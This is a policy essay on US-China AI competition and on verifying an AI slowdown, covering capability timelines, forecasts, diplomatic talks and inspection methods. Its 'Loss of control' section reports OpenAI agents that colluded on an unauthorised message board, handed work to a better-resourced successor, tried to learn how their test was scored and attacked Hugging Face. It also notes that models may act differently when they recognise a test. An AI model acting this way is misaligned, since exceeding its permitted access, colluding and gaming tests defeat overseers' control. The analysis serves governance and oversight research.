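Nobody can give a comparable date for dangerous capabilities in biology. AISI can build an imitation company and count how often a model breaks in, but it can't ask novices to finish a biological weapon. Testers instead measure parts of the work, such as whether a model can explain why an experiment failed. The results rarely show whether a real attacker would succeed.

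As Bengio and colleagues noted, the companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models had the dangerous capability. Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT Agent that July. The capability may therefore have arrived in 2025, or it may still be some way off. The lack of a known attack does not prove that it has yet to arrive, since an attacker also needs materials, skill with laboratory equipment and a motive.

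A head start is worth less in biology than in hacking. A company can repair software within days of learning about a flaw, but a vaccine takes months at best and has to reach millions of people. The safeguards on a closed model also stop protecting people once an open-weight model can do the same things. The most useful form of cooperation would be a limit on publishing the weights of such models. The United States and China could start it, but every other country with a developer near the frontier would also have to be bound by it. Both have an unusually clear interest in starting it, because an epidemic would reach them both.

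### Automated AI research

The most common measure of progress towards automated research is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR records how long skilled people take on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI model. It fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for people. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the AI can work alone. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

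*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that the time horizon of AI models now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. If the trend continues, they will reach a working month, about 167 hours, around September 2027.

How far to trust that date depends on which part of the measurement is wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time hardly changes, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the present rate, an error of that size shifts the date by only about four months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more serious objection. It compares horizons extrapolated from METR's tests,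 at 80% success, with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If the factor of 33 stayed constant, real work would trail the tests by 18 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, which would mean the delay is getting longer.

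METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and AI has improved most on tasks of this kind. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the measures showing acceleration were mostly in programming and mathematics. METR's November update added tasks that require judgement, which research also requires because someone has to decide which experiments are worth running. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

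Even so, AI is speeding up at least one company a great deal. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Its own models supplied the ratings, so the exact share deserves little weight. METR provided a better, outside check. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and looked at unpublished data. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. With models from all developers included, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. *AI Is Speeding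 Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was not part of the investigation. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute grows as before, algorithms have to supply all of the extra speed. Suppose they used to supply a share a of progress. To double the total, they must now improve

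1 + 1/a

times as fast, which is three times if a is one half and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds. Algorithms in turn need both labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, output grows with the square root of each, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra gets four to nine times as much labour. She then raises the figure to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The assumption of equal importance is a convenient one, and the answer changes a lot without it.

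Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which means roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. It told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold.

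Automated research is the dangerous capability that most needs a verified slowdown, and its arrival is the hardest for foreigners to see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. This is reasonable for anyone protecting a lead, but it leaves Beijing guessing how close the United States is to automating research.

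### Loss of control

An incident involving OpenAI's agents in July is the best evidence so far of what losing control might look like. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a very difficult hacking test, and each was meant to work alone. About 1,200 found one another on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that started the board passed its work to a successor with a bigger computing budget, which assigned jobs to the others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Until the investigation, people had believed that only one or two had taken part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

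Two METR employees, one of them Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had asked them to hack, so the alarming part is their choice of target and how they organised the attack. Nothing in METR's account suggests that they sought power for its own sake or would have resisted shutdown. But agents with a harmless goal had still formed a large conspiracy against their instructions, and a more capable group might be much harder to find. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

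If the agents had attacked a Chinese company, Beijing could easily have mistaken the attack for an American operation. The alert system that Trump and Xi later agreed on is meant for such a case. Its alerts would be only as accurate as the developer's knowledge, though, and an early alert that blamed one or two agents would have missed hundreds of others.

### What the forecasters expect

The forecasts of late 2026 look wildly inconsistent until one sees what each of them is about.

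| Who | When they said it | What they forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median) |
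| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 (median) |

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the first forecast, which assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Nextgov/FCW reported the revision by Sentinel, a forecasting group, in November. The Forecasting Research Institute published its survey in June, and its medians are conditional on the milestone being reached this century.

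Much of the twenty-year gap arises because the institute's test requires AI to master every profession. An AI that designs better AI but is a mediocre lawyer would meet the AI Futures Project's standard but not the institute's. The institute also polled people in April and May, before the attack on Hugging Face and METR's assessment of Anthropic. The 2047 date is of little use to a government worried about hacking or automated research, because neither danger requires AI that can do every job.

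The early forecasts have a different weakness, which is that they moved a long way in response to one estimate, by METR, based largely on evidence the public cannot read. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. Within a week of METR publishing its estimate, all three forecasters thought that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, had previously given even odds of it happening before 2029.

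*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI research being automated over the course of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and by July they thought 75% was more accurate. They had predicted faster progress than occurred, but they were much closer than people who expected little to happen.

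Others have moved in the same direction. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These forecasts are not fully independent, since most of the forecasters were reacting to the same METR report. Still, a government would be reckless to treat 2027 as a fringe possibility.

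### Early or late

Early arrival hurts diplomacy and security but helps export controls. The table shows roughly what the United States could rely on in three different years.

| If the danger arrives in | China's supply of chips | Security at American developers | Time for diplomacy from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Shortage probably at its worst | The strongest protection is not ready | Months |
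| 2029 | Probably still short, unless Chinese memory production or smuggling grows quickly | The strongest protection may be ready | Two to three years |
| Early 2030s | May be much larger | Ready, if developers kept investing | Four years or more |

A country that expects to act alone could be better off if dangerous capabilities arrive around 2029 than if they arrive earlier or later. The usual worry is that an early arrival leaves too little time to negotiate and a late one leaves too small a lead. Around 2029, chip controls would probably still hold, and developers could have finished the buildings and hardware needed to keep out a determined state. A country that expects to need a treaty should hope for a later date, provided it uses the extra time. China's growing strength would then matter less, and might even help, because China would no longer be signing as the weaker party.

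The United States could try to reach the better years by slowing down, but it can't gain much time without giving up the lead it hoped to protect. If a chip shortage holds the rival to three-quarters speed, as in the earlier example, slowing to the same speed gains only four months for every year that the danger would be away at full speed.

Preparing too late for dangerous capabilities is worse than preparing too early. A government that prepares for 2027 when the danger comes in 2033 will have paid for security earlier than necessary and spent a few extra years in talks with Beijing. If the danger comes in 2027 and the government has planned for 2033, its only good option will be to halt its own companies' AI development and hope that is enough.

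### When AI speeds up its own development

The faster AI progresses, the larger the capability gap that a lead of a given number of months represents. At METR's present rate of progress, a model six months behind the best can do tasks about a third as long, roughly eight and a half hours compared with 27. If progress were half as fast, a model six months behind could do tasks more than half as long as the leader's.

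Suppose that AI doubles the pace of research for whoever reaches a certain level of capability, and that a rival reaches that level six months after the leader. In those six months, the leader makes as much progress as would previously have taken a year. The rival then speeds up too but stays six months behind, which is now equivalent to a year of research at the old pace. If AI made research ten times faster instead, the six-month lead would be equivalent to five years. That could be enough for a decisive military advantage, and a rival who sees it coming has good reason to act before the leader reaches that level.

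But the larger gap does not allow a longer pause. If the leader stops at the end of those six months, the rival will by then have the same automated researchers and will make up the five years' worth of progress in another six months.

Chips can change this result. In the simple model that Cotra uses, research output is proportional to the square root of labour times compute. While people do the research, a country with nine times its rival's compute and the same number of researchers gets three times the output. Once AI does all the research, labour also comes from chips, and the same country gets nine times the output. Export controls would therefore matter most after automation, if they last that long. Theft of model weights would also do more harm than it does today, since it would give the rival automated researchers as well as a product.

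Treaties would also have to allow for faster progress. A limit that negotiators expect to last two years would last one year at Anthropic's estimated speed, and about ten weeks if progress were ten times as fast as they expected.

### How long the first developer keeps a capability

Amodei estimated in May 2026 that Chinese models would match Mythos in six to twelve months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. In April, his colleague Newton Cheng, who works on hacking risks at Anthropic, had said it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread, possibly to people with no interest in using them safely.

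American competitors were the quickest to catch up. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks within weeks, though not at exploiting flaws, and Anthropic sold a model of the same class to the public in June. How close Chinese models have come depends on the test. By July, Kimi K3 could occasionally take over AISI's weakly defended network, three months after the first reported success by any model, but it never gained full control in the harder Chrome test. AISI estimates that open-weight models generally trail by four to seven months, which implies that they would match April's Mythos Preview between August and November. Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend at exploitation, so open-weight models may not match that skill until well into 2027, near the end of Amodei's range.

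By then American companies will have had stronger models for a long time, and the leader may seem as far ahead as ever. But a hospital with old software is in danger from any model above a fixed level of capability, even if someone else has a better one.

Knowledge of the cryptographic weaknesses may spread fastest, since a rival needs the idea but not the model. Two companies found them separately within months of each other. Neither will publish exact dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the first had them to itself. Both plan to finish moving to the new encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. A Chinese developer six months behind could make the same discovery at about that time, when many other organisations will probably have barely started the move.

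## Whether an agreement can be reached and checked in time

Even if an agreement is necessary, the United States and China may not be able to reach one in time. If dangerous capabilities arrive in 2027, they have only months to negotiate, and each will want a way to check that the other is complying. During 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to American officials, to keep people involved in military decisions, but neither has promised to slow AI development.

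### The September agreement

The new dialogue began in New York on September 20, during trade talks between Scott Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Bessent then told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

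Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), and each government published its own account of what the leaders had settled. The White House released a *Fact Sheet* (2026), which Berkowitz (2026) summarises in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement was a single page with few details, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

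| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI, which both sides agreed to use | Artificial intelligence |
| Dialogue | On the risks and benefits of SI, meeting again by November | On the risks and benefits of AI, meeting again in November |
| Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
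| Armed forces | Faster work on crisis communications | A memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them |

The two accounts differ mainly in the name, and this is probably just branding, since SI is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. But if the channel were only for superintelligence in the usual sense, the governments would have nothing to report on it yet, and it would not have covered the attack by OpenAI's agents in July. The governments will have to agree on what the channel covers before anyone can use it with confidence.

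They have left other basic questions open too. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan also leaves out the private sector. The developer will usually learn of an incident first, so a government can warn its rival quickly only if the developer reports quickly. California's AI safety law gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The longer deadline is too slow for a channel meant to stop a foreign government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

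Messages on an agreed channel may also go unanswered. After American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful about the new system because it only requires the two countries to recognise that the same accidents could hurt both, not to trust each other first.

### November in Shenzhen

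The state-linked social media account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuantantian) reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the negotiators had run short of time in September and left the details for November. It listed three aims for the November talks. The first is to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The second is to decide which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what to do about a government that fails to report one. The third is for China to take a full part in discussions of AI governance and for more countries to have a say.

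Bessent described less demanding aims on November 10. Lawder and Freifeld report that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Such an exchange would not oblige either country to adopt the other's practices, or to test anything.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he said they had agreed to set AI safety rules jointly, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported. Yet in Shenzhen he had also warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). These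 positions are compatible if he accepts a few rules between the two countries and rejects global ones, but he has not named any rule he would accept.

The clearest result concerned military AI, but the evidence for it is an interview. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by SI. In the same interview he spoke of "major military actions" and "major military operation", which would exclude many decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both wordings. Xi's public appeal was broader and vaguer. He wanted Washington and Beijing to work together on the dangers of AI and keep people in charge of it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

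*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military pledge would work. Checking compliance would be very hard, because an officer who approves a target every few seconds on a computer's advice is involved in the decision, and the same weapon might need only a software update to fire without him. The pledge could still discourage commanders from automating the most dangerous decisions, as the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons may have done.

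On November 24, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin that the next session of the dialogue was still due that month. Neither government appears to have published results from it since. The table shows where each step falls on the scale from no cooperation to a verified halt.

| Step | Place on the scale | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Alert system | Incident channel | A definition of an incident, deadlines, named staff |
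| Memorandum between the armed forces | Incident channel | Public details |
| Exchange of testing practices | Just below shared testing standards | Any common test, or a duty to use one |
| Human involvement in military decisions | A promise about how to use AI, which limits neither its spread nor its pace | An agreed text and a way to check it |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Impossible to place | Any content |

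The two governments have announced no measures in the lower half of the scale, where countries limit the spread of models or the pace of development. Abiri calls the incident system a good first step, but notes that it operates only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

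### What inspectors would need to know

To verify a slowdown, each country has to find the other's chips, including any hidden ones, and know what they are computing. Two studies from July 2025 examined how governments might do this.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford paper by Ben Harack and colleagues, assumes that governments would try to cheat but still concludes that countries could verify many agreements without speculative new technology. Existing hardware would be enough for some, while others would take about one to two years of research and negotiation. RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to oversee work on thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers.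 The paper warns that engineers have yet to build many of these devices or test them against a determined cheat.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | New chips leaving known factories | Chips already smuggled or stockpiled | Partly, but nobody combines American and Chinese records |
| Inspecting data centres | How many chips a site has and how they are connected | What the chips compute, and secret sites | Yes, but no agreement allows it |
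| Monitoring power use | Large sites, and whether they are running | Small sites, and the purpose of the work | Yes for size, not reliably for purpose |
| Examining what chips run | Work that differs from what the owner declared | Work on undeclared chips | In experiments, but not against a hostile state |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Secret sites and secret research | Small projects with loyal staff | Somewhat in the United States, hardly at all in China |

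### Counting chips and visiting data centres

Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips at the factory. They would have to count accurately, because even a small error could miss a large amount of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia expects to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. Missing one per cent would leave the equivalent of 230,000 H100s uncounted, nearly three times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus. At half their top speed, that many H100s could in principle take only a few hours to complete a training run large enough for MIRI's treaty to ban.

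Inspectors can also use signals from chips to locate them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to respond to a server. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within a millisecond must be less than 100 kilometres from the server, since the signal has to travel both ways. But the software was optional, and a chip won't respond if its owner has disconnected it. Inspectors would then know that the chip was missing, but not whether it was broken or in a secret data centre.

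China may not accept an American-designed location device. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20 chip, after US lawmakers called for tracking features in exported chips. A device that reports a chip's location to a foreign company might also report other things, or let that company switch the chip off. Both countries would have to examine the design, and preferably build the device together.

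Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips and look at the cables without any such device. Checking the cables is useful because training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a small group of chips can run a finished model for customers. An agreement could therefore allow fast connections within each group and only slow ones between groups. The data centre could still serve its customers but would be badly suited to the largest training runs.

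Developers have ways around this limit. Some training methods exchange data much less often. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, groups of chips can generate the attempts separately. The limit would slow these methods less than ordinary training, and inspectors could not detect them by looking at the cables.

### Measuring electricity

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a great deal of electricity and gives off most of it as heat. Inspectors could put a meter on the power line, but the amount of computing done with that electricity depends on the chips. Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger's computers can draw 286 megawatts and have the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. An H100 uses about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so the same power could run about 220,000 of them. An owner who secretly replaced old chips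 with better ones could almost triple the site's capacity without changing the meter reading.

Patterns in power use may reveal more. Customer demand tends to rise and fall with the time of day, while a long training run uses nearly constant power, with brief dips when the chips save their work or wait for each other. If the operator is honest, a power meter might therefore distinguish training from serving customers. A cheating operator could flatten the pattern by running pointless calculations at night or using batteries.

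Small sites are even harder to detect from their power use. Ten thousand H100s need about 13 megawatts, so a site running them could pass for an ordinary industrial plant. Power monitoring would work much better for checking the giant data centres of 2026 than for finding a hidden project.

### Looking at the computation itself

Inspectors can check what a chip has done by repeating some of its computation. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights, along with a record of the data and code used since the last save. The developer gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record, so it cannot alter the records later without being detected. The inspectors then choose a few stretches of the training run at random, repeat each one from the weights saved at its start, and check whether they get the weights saved at its end.

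They do not need to repeat much. If a share f of the stretches is false and the inspectors check n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If one in ten stretches of a developer's training is false, 29 checks give a 95% chance of finding a false one. Reaching the same chance takes about 300 checks if only one in a hundred is false. If the training is divided into 10,000 stretches, 300 checks repeat just 3% of the work.

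Checking a developer's work by repeating it has two technical difficulties. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so the results rarely match exactly even when the developer is honest, and inspectors have to allow a margin of error that a dishonest developer might exploit. Inspectors also need the developer's data, code and weights, which its security staff are trying to protect. The two countries could repeat the work in a small sealed data centre that reports only whether the results match, but both would have to trust the chips inside it.

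A chip could instead record its own work and sign the record with a secret key, but this is hard to rely on when the party being checked owns the chip. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted the keys that processors use to prove they are running approved software, and used them to undermine Nvidia's protections as well. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and a government checking a rival's data centres would have to assume the rival has it. Tamper-proof seals and surprise visits would help, but nobody has shown that they would stop a state from cheating.

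Even perfect records cover only the chips that have them. A government could declare 95% of its chips, let inspectors examine every calculation on those, and train a model on the other 5%.

### People who know

An employee may know about a secret data centre that no sensor has found. Employees are also almost the only source of evidence about forbidden research, which may need few chips. Large projects are harder to keep secret because more people have to keep quiet. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 500 people would have a 99% chance of being exposed within the year, and one with 20 people would have an 18% chance.

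Governments can lower these figures a lot by choosing loyal staff, telling each person very little, and punishing anyone who talks. If the chance per person falls to 0.1%, even the project with 500 people has only a 39% chance of exposure. California protects some employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers, but an engineer at a Chinese military laboratory would take a far greater risk by speaking up. An agreement could promise such people asylum and money, though Beijing would probably regard that as recruiting spies.

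Several imperfect methods of detecting violations are much better than one, because a cheat who keeps chips off the factory records must also power them, find staff to run them and keep their output secret. If three independent methods each miss a violation half the time, all three miss it only one time in eight. The methods are not fully independent, however, because the same government may control the factory records, the power company and the police.

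### Why a halt is easier to check than a slowdown

Today's methods are best at showing whether a large data centre is running at all. Inspectors could confirm a complete shutdown with a power meter and a thermal camera, without seeing any code. If the data centre may keep serving customers but train only at an agreed speed, inspectors have to know what the chips are doing, and the methods for that are the least mature. But a complete shutdown would be harder to agree on politically, since neither government would readily shut down services that a billion people use. One compromise would be to switch off the largest training sites and leave others open with slow connections. This would be crude and would do little to limit research that uses small numbers of chips.

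There may also be too little time. Harack and colleagues estimated that the harder agreements would take one to two years of preparation, but a year later the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* still wrote that the tools for a coordinated slowdown did not exist. If both governments started serious work in January 2027, they might have those tools between January 2028 and January 2029. Yet the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. An agreement that had to take effect that year would rely on chip counts, power meters, visits to known data centres and ordinary spying. These could give each side fair confidence that the other had stopped work at its largest known sites, but little confidence that it had slowed down everywhere.

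### Research that rivals could share

The United States and China could develop the missing tools together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It identifies verification and shared protocols, meaning common procedures for handling AI systems, as promising areas for cooperation.

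Verification is a particularly good subject for joint research because a country gains little from keeping its methods secret. A better way to seal a chip or repeat a calculation does not make anyone's model more capable. Each side also has more reason to trust a device if its own engineers have tried to break it. The engineers can run these tests on old chips with a harmless model, so neither side has to open its best laboratory to the other.

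Other safety research is harder to share. To test whether a model could help make a biological weapon, experts have to write questions that cover what a weapon maker would need to know, and a rival could use those questions to train a model. Governments could exchange the general method and the pass mark but keep the questions secret. Research on controlling models poses a similar problem, because a technique that makes an AI follow its developer's intentions also makes it a more useful product or weapon.

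The United States and the Soviet Union did something comparable with nuclear tests. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but it did not enter into force until 1990, partly because the United States doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The experiments helped settle the dispute, and the governments agreed on stronger checks. Joint experiments can therefore make an agreement possible, but these took place 14 years after the treaty was signed.

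### A treaty that waits for the danger

Governments that disagree about when AI will become dangerous could sign a conditional treaty, which imposes limits only after AI reaches an agreed level of capability. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory proposed one in *Time* in November 2024. The signatories would commit to halting unsafe training once their AI safety institutes judged that a loss of control was near. A government that thinks this will never happen gives up little by signing, and one that fears it will happen soon gets a commitment from its rival while the rival is still willing to make one.

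Choosing the trigger is difficult. Developers can measure a capability only after they have built a model that has it, and the first such model may be an unreleased one inside a private company. The government of the leading country would then have to report its own company's success, knowing that the report would halt the company's work. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, instead recommends strict oversight of any development above a compute threshold, with safety institutes able to pause it if the risk is unacceptable. Inspectors can measure compute before training ends, but the institutes would have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improve.

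Preparation has to begin well before the trigger. Suppose that a capability doubles every d months and inspectors need P months to get ready. If the limits apply at level K, preparation must start when AI reaches

K × 2^(−P/d)

The table uses METR's doubling time of 3.6 months and a trigger of one working month (167 hours) on METR's time-horizon scale. At the present rate, AI would reach that trigger around September 2027.

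| Time needed to prepare | Level at which preparation must start | When AI reaches that level |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 53 hours | About March 2027 |
| 12 months | 17 hours | Already passed |
| 24 months | 1.6 hours | Passed in 2025 |

Harack and colleagues expect harder agreements to take one to two years, so governments that set this trigger would already be late. A conditional treaty therefore needs some duties that apply as soon as countries sign it. Countries would have to start registering chips, training inspectors and building a sealed data centre for repeating calculations, but the limits on AI itself could wait. These preparations would cost far less than a slowdown, and a government that doubts the danger could accept them as insurance. However, it would have to let foreigners see where its chips are years before it believed this was necessary.

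The treaty would also come under the most strain just as it took effect, because the leading country would be close to the capability that made the treaty necessary and would have more to gain from leaving than when it signed. Arms control treaties commonly let a member withdraw after three or six months' notice. At the rate METR currently measures, the length of task that AI can do would more than triple in six months, so the treaty's limits and the other members' right to inspect would have to stay in force until the notice period ended.
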